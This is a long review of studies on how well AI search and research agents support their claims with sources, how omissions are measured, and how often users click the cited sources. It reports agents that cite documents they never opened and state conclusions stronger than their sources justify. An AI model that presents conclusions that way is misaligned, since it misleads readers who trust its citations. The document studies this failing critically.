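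*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of more searching by varying the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Between the lowest limit and the highest, the share of claims that passed a check against the cited page fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6. But at every limit, more than 92% of the links worked and more than 92% of the pages were relevant. A reader who checked only that the page existed and was on the right subject would have noticed almost no decline.

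The 2023 audit found that search engines with more accurate citations tended to give answers that seemed less useful. Across the four search engines, the correlation between citation precision and perceived usefulness was −0.96. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the lowest usefulness ratings, apparently because it often copied from its sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied passages about biological evolution, so its sources supported the text but the text didn't answer the question.

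Four systems are too few to establish a general rule, and later results show that the conflict isn't inevitable. DeepTRACE has no ratings of usefulness, but GPT-5's research mode had both the highest share of relevant statements and the highest citation accuracy of the six systems in the table.

### Conclusions that go beyond the evidence

Audits from 2026 suggest that real sources that don't support the text are now a bigger problem than invented ones. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions and found that almost every citation led to a real paper, but 15.9% of those papers didn't support the claims they were cited for.

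Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, examined conclusions that combine several sources. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. One AI agent collected passages that supported each conclusion, and another searched the same documents for passages that limited or contradicted it. A language model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers treated conclusions that scored 3 or more as materially misleading.

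On one set of research questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. A reader who opens one or two links is unlikely to notice this kind of fault, because individual sources may well agree with the conclusion, while the qualification may be further down the page or in another cited paper.

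The models often cited documents they had not opened. Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited. For the rest, it relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Sonnet 5 opened 2%. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the share of misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Supplying only the documents or only the instructions helped much less.

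The percentages may be too high, because a human annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the language model had scored 3 or more. Two people who scored the same 73 conclusions gave identical scores 58% of the time, but their scores were almost always within one point of each other.

Models can also overstate how closely a paper matches a question. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested whether six systems could tell if anyone had already studied a research question. In one test the researchers supplied the papers, and independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a paper was a near match. In another, the systems made 138 such errors, but in most of these cases they also acknowledged that the question was still open. A system could therefore be right about whether a question was open and still describe a cited paper incorrectly.

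### Weak points of the method

Language models make it affordable to check tens of thousands of claims, but their mistakes affect the result. If 5% of claims lack support, and the model misjudges 5% of supported claims and 5% of unsupported ones, the audit would report that 9.5% lack support, nearly double the true figure. Such errors matter more as the search systems improve.

The judges' quality varies between audits. In DeepTRACE, the language model's verdicts on support correlated only 0.62 with human verdicts in a check of 100 cases out of about 80,000. In the audit of AI Overviews, people agreed with 98 of 100 verdicts. But the people checking worked from the same matched sources as the model, so they may have missed support on other pages.

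Auditors also have to decide how to treat pages they can't read. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues excluded about 15% of web addresses, mostly because of paywalls or missing pages. This gives a fair estimate only if the unread pages support the text as often as the others do. Onweller and colleagues counted inaccessible pages as failed links. This is closer to the experience of a reader without a subscription, but it is a poor measure of whether the citation is correct. Xu and colleagues kept the visible part of 262 paywalled pages, so a claim that depended on the hidden part could count as unsupported.

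The support for a claim may also be on a page other than the one it links to. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and found that some claims matched search results that the system had retrieved but not cited. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with all the pages its Overview cited, so a claim with the wrong link could still count as supported. Their figure of 89% therefore probably overstates how often the nearest link supports the claim.

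Onweller and colleagues used a stricter rule. They treated a link at the end of a passage as a citation for every preceding sentence that had no link of its own, so a source meant only for the last sentence could fail several times. This rule partly explains their pass rates of 39% to 77% for leading models.

Audits also go out of date quickly, and newer models don't always do better. In the same tests, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 77% of the checks and its successor, Opus 4.6, passed 54%. GPT-5.2 passed 59% and GPT-5.4 passed 48%. A model's pass rate can also change with the number of searches it makes, so an audit's results apply to a specific product and its settings at the time of testing.

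### Citation support is not truth

A support rate doesn't measure whether an answer is true, as Liu and colleagues stressed in 2023. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues didn't test whether the answers were right. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how websites get into AI answers, describes an audit of 19,154 cited pages in which a detector labelled about 16% as AI-generated. Those pages aren't necessarily false, but a reader who follows a link to one may be going from one AI-written text to another.

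A source can also be accurate but unsuitable. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) criticises support checks for ignoring whether a source suits the user's question. For example, a manufacturer's website may be a good source for a food supplement's ingredients but a poor one for whether the supplement works.

The share of false statements can therefore be higher or lower than the share of unsupported ones. For example, if sources support 89% of statements, 11% are unsupported. If 3% of the supported statements are false because the source is wrong, and 40% of the unsupported statements are false, then the overall share of false statements is 0.89 × 3% + 0.11 × 40% ≈ 7%. If 15% of the supported statements were false instead, it would be about 18%. The audits measure how many statements are supported, but not how many of the supported or unsupported statements are false.

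A system can also raise its support rate by leaving out findings that are hard to source. Measuring coverage requires a separate list of what the report should have included.

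## Measuring what a report leaves out

An auditor can test a suspect claim directly, but to identify an omission, somebody first has to decide what the report should have contained. Suppose a report states ten findings. An auditor can work out its support rate from those findings and their sources, but its coverage depends on how many other findings exist and which of them matter. If the auditor lists 12 important findings, including those ten, the report covers 83% of them. If a stricter auditor lists 40, the same report covers 25%.

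The list can come from experts who research the question themselves or, when the text summarises a single document, from that document.

### Lists of required points

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which sets shared tasks for researchers who build search systems. One of the 2025 tasks, DRAGUN, asked for cited reports of up to 250 words telling readers what they should know to judge whether a news article is trustworthy. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026) explains how TREC's assessors marked the reports.

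For each of 30 articles, three assessors independently researched the open web and wrote questions that a good report should answer, with short expected answers and supporting links. One assessor then merged the three lists into at most ten questions, each worth four points ("have to know"), two ("good to know") or one ("nice to know"). For a Verge article about Epic Games suing Apple, one four-point question was "What is The Verge?" The expected answers covered the site's owner and its record for factual reporting.

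The assessors wrote these lists without using the systems' reports. A list compiled from the reports couldn't include anything that every system had missed.

An expected answer scores 1 if the report gives its key elements, 0.5 if it gives some of them, and 0 if the report omits or contradicts it. An invented example:

| Question | Weight | Scores of the expected answers | Average | Weight × average |
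|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who publishes the article? | 4 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Is its main statistic right? | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| What else has the author written? | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Coverage = (2 + 2 + 0) ÷ (4 + 2 + 1) = 57%

Eight teams submitted 840 reports. The reports gave the expected answer fully or partly in 12.8% of all comparisons, contradicted it in 0.8% and didn't address it in 86.4%. Five of the 28 systems scored almost zero, often because they repeated their instructions instead of writing a report. Without those five, the share not addressed would still be about 83%.

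Zhang (2026) reports in *Development and Evaluation of Assistive AI Systems for Assessing News Trustworthiness* that the best system covered 23.0% of the weighted points and contradicted 1.3%. An auditor who looked only for contradictions would have found little wrong with it.

Coverage was low partly because the systems had only 250 words to address an average of 18 expected answers. They also had to search a collection of web pages from before 2022, while the assessors used the live web in 2025. The 23% is therefore weak evidence of how much a commercial product would cover when it searches today's web and writes thousands of words.

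Some gaps may exist because systems stopped searching too soon. The best system, which the organisers built, checked after each round whether it had enough evidence, and it stopped after one round for 18 of the 30 articles. *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Salesforce system for sales briefings that defines what counts as enough evidence before each step, then searches until it finds it. On a checklist of 124 questions, its coverage score was about 13% higher than those of OpenAI's and Google's research agents when all three used only public web search. The test covered only ten customers, and the people who ran it had built the Salesforce system. The test could use a fixed checklist because every briefing followed the same template, but most questions from the public don't follow one.

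Coverage scores can also favor reports that don't disclose their gaps. The best DRAGUN system sometimes wrote that it had found no information on a topic, such as a website's ownership or editorial practices. These sentences used up words and rarely earned points, so Zhang advises leaving most of them out. But such a sentence may be the only warning a reader gets that the search failed.

Experts also disagree about what belongs on the list. For a similar task in 2024, several assessors wrote questions about each of 50 articles. Zhang divided the number of words that two lists shared by the number that appeared in either, ignoring common words such as "the". The average was 0.165. At that rate, two lists of 40 different words each would share about 11. The measure misses paraphrases, so actual agreement was probably higher, but different assessors would still have produced a different standard.

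AI systems aren't yet a good substitute for the assessors. In 2025 the organisers gave Perplexity's research mode the assessors' instructions. Its questions covered 35% of the weighted list, the best result of any system. In the 2024 data, lists from different AI systems overlapped more with each other (0.210) than with the assessors' lists (0.169). Agreement among several AI systems is therefore weak evidence that a list is complete.

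### Comparing a summary with its source

An auditor can find what a summary of one document leaves out by listing the facts in the document and checking which ones the summary includes. Comparing the summary with an expert's summary is quicker but less reliable, because experts leave things out too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 notes by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy. In one of the two collections of notes, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies of all grades.

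Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, propose a test that doesn't look for the fact in the summary at all. It uses the probability that a language model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, given what comes before it. The steps are:

1. Choose a fact in the source, such as "Nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well."
2. Give a language model the source and calculate the average log-probability of the tokens in the summary.
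3. Change only that fact in the source, for example to "nearly two thirds", and repeat the calculation for the same summary.
4. Subtract the second result from the first.

A large drop suggests that the summary contains the fact, because its wording no longer fits the changed source, while a small drop suggests that the fact is missing. In an invented example, changing the fact lowers the average by 0.30, from −2.00 to −2.30, for a summary that mentions the schools' results, but by only 0.02, from −2.10 to −2.12, for one that doesn't. The full method averages the drop over up to three different replacements.

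The researchers tried this on 80 pairs of summaries from a collection of meeting transcripts. The summaries in each pair differed only in whether they included the chosen fact. With four language models, the test gave a randomly chosen incomplete summary a higher omission score than a randomly chosen complete one 76% to 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the best other method they tried reached 64%. When they changed a fact other than the chosen one, the result fell to 53% to 55%, so the test responds to the particular fact.

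The test also responds to wording. Rephrasing a fact without changing its meaning can lower the probability of a summary that uses the original words. With one replacement per fact, the test was right between 71% and 78% of the time, but between 59% and 62% once the researchers subtracted the effect of rephrasing. Much of its apparent success may therefore come from matching phrases.

COVERAGE-TRACE tests one fact at a time, and someone has to choose which facts matter. It also needs a source to alter, so it can't detect a finding on a page that an AI search system never retrieved.

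### AI judges and missing material

Auditors already use language models to judge whether sources support a report, and using them to find omissions too would be convenient. Fox and colleagues tested this on medical notes, because many doctors now use AI products that draft a note from a recorded consultation. They made 500 pairs, each with a complete note and a copy containing one flaw. The flaw was a deleted main statement of a fact in 298 copies and an addition or alteration in the other 202.

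The judges read the transcript and a note. The eight designs differed in whether the judge had to check for completeness as well as accuracy, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score out of ten, and whether it answered once or eight times. Counting ties as half, the judges rated the flawed note below the complete version in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was added or altered content, but in 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Choosing at random would give 50%.

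In real use, a judge has only one note and no complete version to compare it with. The best design that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, so a flag was very weak evidence of an omission. The best yes-or-no design flagged 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of complete ones.

Fox and colleagues tried five remedies:

- **Wider instructions.** Telling the judge to check completeness as well as accuracy improved its ranking of the pairs by 4 to 8 percentage points.
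- **Scores instead of verdicts.** This added 4 to 7 points.
- **Repeated answers.** Combining eight answers added 1 to 5 points.
- **Different wording.** One judge's instructions contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting it lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%. Telling the judge to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%, but in every version the judge also flagged 12.1% of complete notes.
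- **Automatic rewriting of the instructions.** A program searched for better wording, but the improvements disappeared on consultations it hadn't used.

None of these made a judge good enough to use. Replacing the open question "Is anything missing?" with a series of checks helped more, though most omissions still went unnoticed. In one version, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note and grades their importance. A judge then looks for each fact in the note, and the system flags the note if a critical fact is absent. This caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt with similar instructions that allowed the model to reason caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost.

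Most of the improvement came from having the judge assess each fact on the list separately, rather than from the list itself. When the judge gave one overall score, it ranked 57% of the pairs correctly without the list and 63% with it. When it gave a separate verdict on every fact, it ranked 79% correctly.

Averaging those verdicts into a coverage score makes omissions much harder to detect. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 lowers the score only slightly. At the same rate of false alarms, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of omissions, while a cut-off on the average caught 7.6%. A research report with 95% coverage could likewise lack the one finding that would change a decision.

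The open question may work better than the main tests suggest, because those tests used only one family of models and did not let the judges reason. With reasoning, a plain judge ranked 67% of the pairs correctly, up from 57%. A judge from the Gemini family caught about 20% of omissions with at most 3.6% false alarms. The two better methods did worse outside the constructed pairs. Among 261 notes from commercial products, they flagged 22% and 44% of those in which an earlier review had found no fault. Some of those flags may have been correct, since real notes leave out many small facts.

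DRAGUN's organisers also built an AI judge that works from the assessors' lists. It ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the assessors did, with a rank correlation of 0.872. It gave the same label as the assessors in 86.7% of individual comparisons, but a judge that always answered "not addressed" would have agreed with them about 86% of the time. The AI judge is therefore useful for comparing systems but provides weaker evidence about whether a report left out a particular point.

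These judges did badly when asked whether a report left anything out. Someone checking a report with a chatbot would probably do better to list the points they expect the report to cover and ask about each one.

### From retrieved passages to cited papers

The stages inside a system may seem to offer another way to count omissions. Ai2 Scholar QA, the scholarly assistant described earlier, is now part of a larger product called Asta, which displays how many passages it retrieved and how many papers it judged relevant. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2025), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, gave it ten questions about the study of research itself, on 29 October 2025 and again on 2 November. It retrieved about 249 passages per question. Four of the questions from the first round illustrate the range:

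| Subject of the question | Passages retrieved | Papers judged relevant | Papers cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webometrics in 2025 | 250 | 25 | 8 |
| The h-index | 248 | 30 | 40 |
| Open access and citation rates | 249 | 35 | 38 |
| Ways of evaluating research | 235 | 45 | 22 |

One paper can supply many passages, so going from 250 passages to 8 papers doesn't mean that the webometrics report left out 97% of what Asta found. Someone would have to read the 17 relevant papers that the report didn't cite to know whether it left out anything important. They may repeat what the eight cited papers say, or one of them may contain the only evidence against the report's conclusion.

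For half of the questions, Asta cited more papers than it had marked as relevant. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa suspect that hidden steps add and remove papers while the system writes. Asta can also cite the abstract of a paper mentioned in one of its quotes, which may be a simpler explanation for part of the difference. Because the cited papers aren't always a subset of those marked as relevant, dividing the number cited by the number marked as relevant doesn't give a rate of omission.

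Asking the same question twice is more informative. On the first date, the report on open access cited 38 papers. Four days later it cited 29, only 13 of which had appeared in the first report. Together the two reports cited 54 papers, of which the first included 70% and the second 54%. At the other extreme, 21 of the 22 papers cited in the first report on ways of evaluating research appeared again in the second.

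The open access reports are good evidence that neither list of references was complete, even by the system's own standards. But two reports can cite different papers for the same finding, so a researcher would have to compare the reports' findings, not just their references, to tell whether the second reader missed anything that mattered. Even reports with the same findings could both omit something, for example if Asta's index lacks an important paper.

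### Variety and credibility of sources

Aral and colleagues compared AI search with traditional search on a much larger scale. They ran the same 24,000 queries on Google in 2024 and 2025, most of them from collections of real questions, and collected 2.8 million AI and traditional results from 243 countries. They then converted the text of the results into numbers that represent meaning and measured how much the information differed.

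AI results had significantly less variety than traditional results in every subject category. The difference remained after the researchers had a model rewrite a quarter of the results in the same style to check whether AI answers were just more uniformly written.

We would expect AI answers to have less variety if they drop minority views, but lower variety can have other causes. If nine web pages give the correct boiling point of a liquid and one gives a wrong figure, an answer that leaves out the wrong figure has less variety but is better. If nine studies find that a drug works and one large study finds that it doesn't, leaving out the large study is a serious omission. The variety score doesn't separate these cases because it doesn't take into account what the answer should include.

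AI search also linked more often to the 1,000 most visited websites and less often to less visited ones. It linked to fewer sources rated highly credible by the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check and to more rated low in credibility. A site's popularity is therefore a poor guide to its quality here. The ratings apply to whole websites, so they don't show whether a particular page was accurate or what it left out.

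AI answers gave references for only 50% of queries about Covid, compared with 92% of other queries. Readers of answers without references had no cited page to check for missing context.

### Justified selection and harmful omission

Every summary leaves things out, but an omission does harm when the missing material would have changed the reader's conclusion. TREC's assessors used a similar test, giving four points only to questions whose answers might change how a reader sees the article.

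Glassman and colleagues describe a Google search for rates of twins by mother's age. The rates in Google's answer matched the source, so they would have passed a check of citation support. But the answer left out that the rates applied only to women using assisted reproductive technology, which was not what Glassman had asked about. Leaving out how the treatment leads to more twins, while keeping this fact, would have shortened the answer without misleading anyone.

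The answer also left out the rate for women under 35, and Glassman and colleagues couldn't tell why. Glassman was over 35 and signed in to Google, so the system might have included only the ages that applied to her. Leaving out other age groups would be reasonable for someone checking her own chances, but not for someone who wants to know how the chances change with age.

The same omission can therefore matter to one reader but not to another. A patient at a fertility clinic who typed the same words might have needed the figures that misled Glassman. Any list of required points reflects a particular reader's needs, so a report can score well on it and still fail someone with a different purpose.

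Written criteria make judgements of importance more consistent, but they don't eliminate disagreement. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of medical details without guidance, the models' agreement was barely better than chance, at 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A different pair of models, given written criteria, scored 0.66.

Glassman and colleagues recommend an alternative to summaries that keeps the whole document. Their software fades the words that the AI rates as less important but leaves them legible, so readers can skim the darker text and see what they are skipping. This suits a single long document better than a report that draws on dozens of web pages, because the full text of those pages would be too much to skim.

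## Browsing records and surveys: how often people open the sources

Researchers have measured how often people open the sources of AI answers by recording their browsing and by surveying them. The browsing records suggest that people seldom open the sources of the summaries they see in everyday searches, but surveys give much higher figures.

### What Google users clicked in March 2025

In March 2025, people in the United States clicked a link inside a Google AI Overview about 1% of the times one appeared, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*. The report analyses the browsing of 900 adults from a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits by sampling home addresses. They had installed an app that recorded the pages they visited. About 58% of them made at least one search that produced an Overview.

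Pew classified each visit to a Google results page by what the person did next:

| Next action | Page with an Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link in the Overview | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Left the browser for five seconds or more | 26% | 16% |
| Searched Google again or went to some other site (the remainder) | about 65% | about 69% |

The median Overview was 67 words long, which takes about 20 seconds to read, so opening even one source would often have taken longer than reading the whole answer. On a phone, the sources might not have been visible until the reader tapped "Show more".

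Pew had to reconstruct what people had seen, so in April it ran each search again and saved the results page, with up to three links from the Overview. If someone had clicked a fourth link, or one that Google had replaced by April, Pew didn't count it as a click on the Overview. But when a page appeared in both the Overview and the ordinary results, Pew counted any click on it as a click on the Overview. The true rate may be above or below 1%, but even if Pew missed two clicks for every one it counted, the rate would be only 3%.

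A Google spokesperson told the trade publication Search Engine Land that the analysis used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to *Google's AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025). The spokesperson also said that Google sends billions of clicks to websites every day. That can be true even if people almost never click the links in Overviews, because most of those clicks could come from ordinary results.

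The gap between 8% and 15% is harder to interpret than the 1%, because searches that produce Overviews differ from other searches. Someone who asks a simple question, for example, may not need a website. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, therefore fitted a regression to the same data that accounted for each search's wording and each person's habits. For short keyword searches, the odds of clicking an ordinary result were still about half as high when an Overview was present. The gap was smaller for longer searches.

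The regression also suggests that people differ widely in their tendency to click. Someone one standard deviation above average had about five times the average person's odds of clicking a result. A study of unusually keen searchers could therefore find a very different click rate from Pew's.

### Experiments that removed AI answers

Chapekis and colleagues say their data can't show what Overviews cause. Showing that requires taking Overviews away at random, as Agarwal and Sen did for *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All used desktop Chrome and installed an extension that recorded up to two weeks of browsing.

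The researchers randomly assigned 396 participants to ordinary Google Search. For another 374, the extension removed every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. The remaining 295 got AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query. In each of the first two groups, more than 95% of participants noticed no change or weren't sure.

Google produced an Overview for about 42% of searches in the first two groups. The average number of clicks to outside websites per search was as follows:

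| Searches | Overview visible | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All searches with an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Searches without an Overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

When Google produced no Overview, the extension had nothing to remove, and the two groups clicked about equally often. This makes it more likely that the Overviews caused the fall of about 38% in the first row. A June revision of the paper puts the fall at 39.8%, according to PPC Land.

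Nearly all of the effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google placed more than 80% of them. Position alone may not explain this, since Google may put Overviews lower down for searches where people want a website anyway.

Agarwal and Sen counted clicks to outside sites from anywhere on the results page, including the links in the Overview, so their figures don't show how often people opened a cited source. But people visited more websites when the Overview was hidden, even though hiding it also removed its links, so clicks on those links didn't make up for the visits that the Overview's text replaced.

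Those lost visits could affect whether people notice omissions, because someone who opens an ordinary search result may happen upon a fact that the Overview left out. Among participants who stayed for the full two weeks, people with visible Overviews made about 16 outside clicks from searches that had one, compared with about 24 for people whose Overviews were hidden. The groups ran about the same number of searches, so people who saw Overviews didn't compensate by searching more.

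Participants didn't seem to mind the extra clicks. Afterwards, both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. This is some evidence that Overviews don't save people a lot of trouble. The ratings don't show which group ended up better informed, because people can be satisfied with a wrong or incomplete answer and the study didn't test what participants had learned.

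In a ProMarket summary of the experiment, the researchers report no difference between the groups in how long people stayed on the websites they opened or how often they left at once. This is evidence against the idea that Overviews mainly removed idle clicks, because the remaining visits should then have been more purposeful. It isn't decisive, since a purposeful visit can be as short as the ten seconds it may take to check one figure in a source.

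In August 2026, Wang, Gleason and colleagues published a separate experiment with 1,100 people, also conducted during everyday browsing. For a week, one condition removed both Overviews and AI Mode from Google, and another left only AI Mode (Dobler, 2026, *Studie*). *Examining New Research* (Lazuk, 2026) reports that removing the AI features raised the click-through rate to outside websites by 8.8 percentage points, while the AI Mode condition lowered it by 18.8 points.

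The two experiments found fairly similar effects from removing AI answers. Agarwal and Sen found that 40% of all searches, including those that triggered no Overview, led to an outside click when Overviews were visible, compared with 50% when they were hidden. That 10-point difference is close to the 8.8 points Wang and colleagues found, even though they removed AI Mode as well.

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 30% of AI Mode searches led to a click to an outside site, 10 percentage points fewer than on the ordinary search page. But many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the study's extension or found ways around it, and those who stayed probably liked AI Mode more than those who left. The researchers also counted a whole conversation as one search, which gave each search more chances to include a click. They treat the AI Mode results as exploratory.

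Both experiments found that people were less satisfied with AI Mode. They measured trust in different things, so their findings on trust don't conflict. Agarwal and Sen asked about trust in AI-generated information in general and got about the same answers in all three groups. Wang and colleagues found that AI Mode reduced trust in information found on Google. Their participants complained about the narrower range of sources and the difficulty of reaching particular websites, and more of them turned to competing search engines.

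In AI Mode, trust fell, yet people opened fewer websites. If distrust were enough to make people check, clicks should have risen. The interface may have made websites harder to reach, or people may have checked on another search engine, where their clicks wouldn't count as clicks from Google.

These experiments tested an older version of the page. In August 2026 Google confirmed that it was testing Overviews that open by default into a much fuller answer and push the ordinary results further down (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button*, 2026). Since the effect on clicks came from Overviews at the top of the page, longer ones could well reduce clicks further.

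### Researchers using a report tool

People doing a quick Google search have little reason to check sources. Researchers who request a long report on the scientific literature have more at stake, and their tool may make checking easier. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 250,000 queries to Scholar QA and its sister tool PaperFinder between February and August 2025. PaperFinder returns a ranked list of papers with a short note on why each is relevant.

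Users opened Scholar QA's cards of supporting excerpts at a 27% higher rate (in relative terms) on their fourth query than on their first. Haddad and colleagues take this as a sign that users learn they can verify claims this way.

The increase in clicks on evidence could also come partly from people asking different questions as they gained experience, rather than from a new habit of checking. Across both tools, broad explorations of a topic fell from 61% of first queries to 53% of queries after the tenth, while requests for citations or evidence rose from about 6% to nearly 10%. Someone looking for a source to cite will click on evidence whether or not they doubt the report.

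Users rarely clicked through to the cited papers. They clicked a link to a paper in 5.5% of the Scholar QA reports that an AI judge rated as high quality, and in 3.8% of those it rated as low quality. The links led to the paper's page on Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, so some of these readers may have seen only the abstract. Each report had many citations, so the chance that a reader followed any particular one was much lower than these rates.

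The rates are higher than the 1% for links in AI Overviews, but the two are only loosely comparable. Scholar QA's users had chosen a specialist tool and waited about two minutes for an answer. The cards also probably made some visits to the papers unnecessary.

PaperFinder's users clicked 24% fewer links on their fourth query than on their first, apparently because the list gave them enough information about each paper. Experience led to more clicks in the other tool, so the effect of experience depended on what readers could see without clicking.

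About half of Scholar QA's users (50.5%) went back to an earlier report, typically several hours later. They may have wanted to check something, but they could equally have been copying a reference or picking up unfinished work.

The records also show that people don't read these reports from start to finish. Scholar QA displays each section as a title and a one-sentence summary until the user expands it. Users skipped the introduction 43% of the time, and in 52% of reports they expanded sections that weren't next to each other. Readers who don't open the section containing an important qualification will miss it, even though the report includes it.

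Some users did notice omissions. Fewer than 2% of reports received a thumbs up or down, but the most common complaint in the written feedback was that the report wasn't comprehensive enough. One user wrote that "this is leaving out some key details from Magalhaes et al 2013", a paper the user evidently already knew.

### What a click measures

Haddad and colleagues treat a click on a source as a sign of success, because users who clicked on papers were more likely to return to the tool, and better reports received more clicks. Researchers who study checking may instead treat a click as a sign of doubt, but if doubt were the main reason for clicking, the weaker reports should have received more clicks.

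Both motives are plausible, and the record looks the same in either case. When an Overview recommends a running shoe and cites a review, one reader might open the review to check that it recommends the shoe, another to look for a discount code before buying, and a third to learn more about running. Only the first is verifying the answer, but the third may be more likely than the first to discover that the review also calls the shoe unsuitable for wide feet.

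People's reasons for opening sources may also vary with the product. Citation Labs, a search marketing company, watched people use ordinary Google search and AI Mode. In ordinary search, they opened websites to discover and compare options, while those who left AI Mode for a website mainly wanted to verify a choice they had already accepted. If this holds more generally, people who click through from AI Mode are more often checking something, but only after they have made a choice, and only about that choice. A person who only wants to confirm that a hotel has parking won't learn about a better hotel that AI Mode didn't mention. The company has a commercial interest in how brands appear in search, so its findings are better treated as suggestive than as estimates.

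A missing click is just as ambiguous. Search companies use the term "good abandonment" for a search that ends without a click because the page answered the question. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) calls this difficult to measure, since people also leave without clicking when a search has failed. The paper's solution is to train an automatic measure on human reviewers' judgements of complete search sessions. Such a measure may identify searches that seemed to succeed, but it can't detect whether a satisfied user believed something false unless the reviewers also checked the answer.

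People can also verify an answer without opening its sources. They may already know the facts, read the supporting passage on a preview card or see that several ordinary search results agree with the Overview. A low click rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that few people check.

Click rates also miss people who run a new search to find information that an Overview left out. Pew's categories would record them as "continuing to search Google", together with people who had moved on to another subject. To measure how often people look for missing information, researchers would have to examine the searches that followed. For example, a search for "side effects" straight after an Overview about a medicine's benefits would be better evidence than a click on one of the links.

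### What people say they do

Eddy (2026), *Americans increasingly come across AI summaries in search results*, reports on a Pew survey from August 2026 in which 77% of US adults said they saw AI summaries at least sometimes when they searched. Some 59% said they saw them often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier. Eddy points out that the summaries may have become more common, or people may have become better at noticing them.

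Another 9% weren't sure how often they saw AI summaries, down from 13% in 2025. People who can't tell whether they have seen a summary can't reliably report how often they opened its sources. Even those who recognise summaries may confuse a link in the summary with the ordinary result just below it, particularly if both lead to the same page.

In a 2025 survey of six countries by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford, about a third of respondents said they always or often clicked the links in AI search answers. People who trusted the answers reported clicking more than people who didn't.

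### Why people who trust the answers may report more clicks

The Reuters Institute found that people who trust AI answers report opening more sources. Under the theory that Ding and colleagues tested, trust means leaving an answer unexamined, so these people should open fewer. The finding and the theory can be reconciled in several ways.

People who distrust AI answers may scroll past them and so truthfully say that they rarely click the links. Those who think the answers are worth reading may treat the links as recommendations for further reading.

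Clicking may also lead to trust. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages supported 89% of the claims in Google's Overviews, so readers who open several sources will usually find that they agree with the text. That gives them some reason to trust the next answer. A survey that measures trust and clicking at the same time can't show which came first.

A survey also compares different people, and people who use AI answers for serious work may both trust them more and click more. An invented example shows how this could hide the effect that the theory predicts. Suppose that 100 people use AI answers for work and another 100 only glance at them:

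| | People who trust AI answers | Of these, often click | People who distrust AI answers | Of these, often click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use them for work | 70 | 28 (40%) | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Only glance at them | 30 | 1.5 (5%) | 70 | 7 (10%) |
| Everyone | 100 | 29.5 (30%) | 100 | 25 (25%) |

People who trust the answers click less than others in their group, but more than others across all 200 people, because most of them are in the group that clicks a lot. To test the theory, a researcher would have to compare people with similar reasons for searching, or follow the same person as their trust changes.

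The records from Agarwal and Sen's experiment fit the theory better than the survey does. Before the experiment, participants rated their trust in AI-generated information on a five-point scale. With Overviews visible, those who chose 4 or 5 made about 0.10 fewer outside clicks per search than everyone else. With Overviews hidden, the gap was only about 0.02. We would expect this pattern if people who trusted the Overviews relied on them instead of visiting websites, but the difference between the two gaps wasn't statistically significant, so it may have been due to chance.

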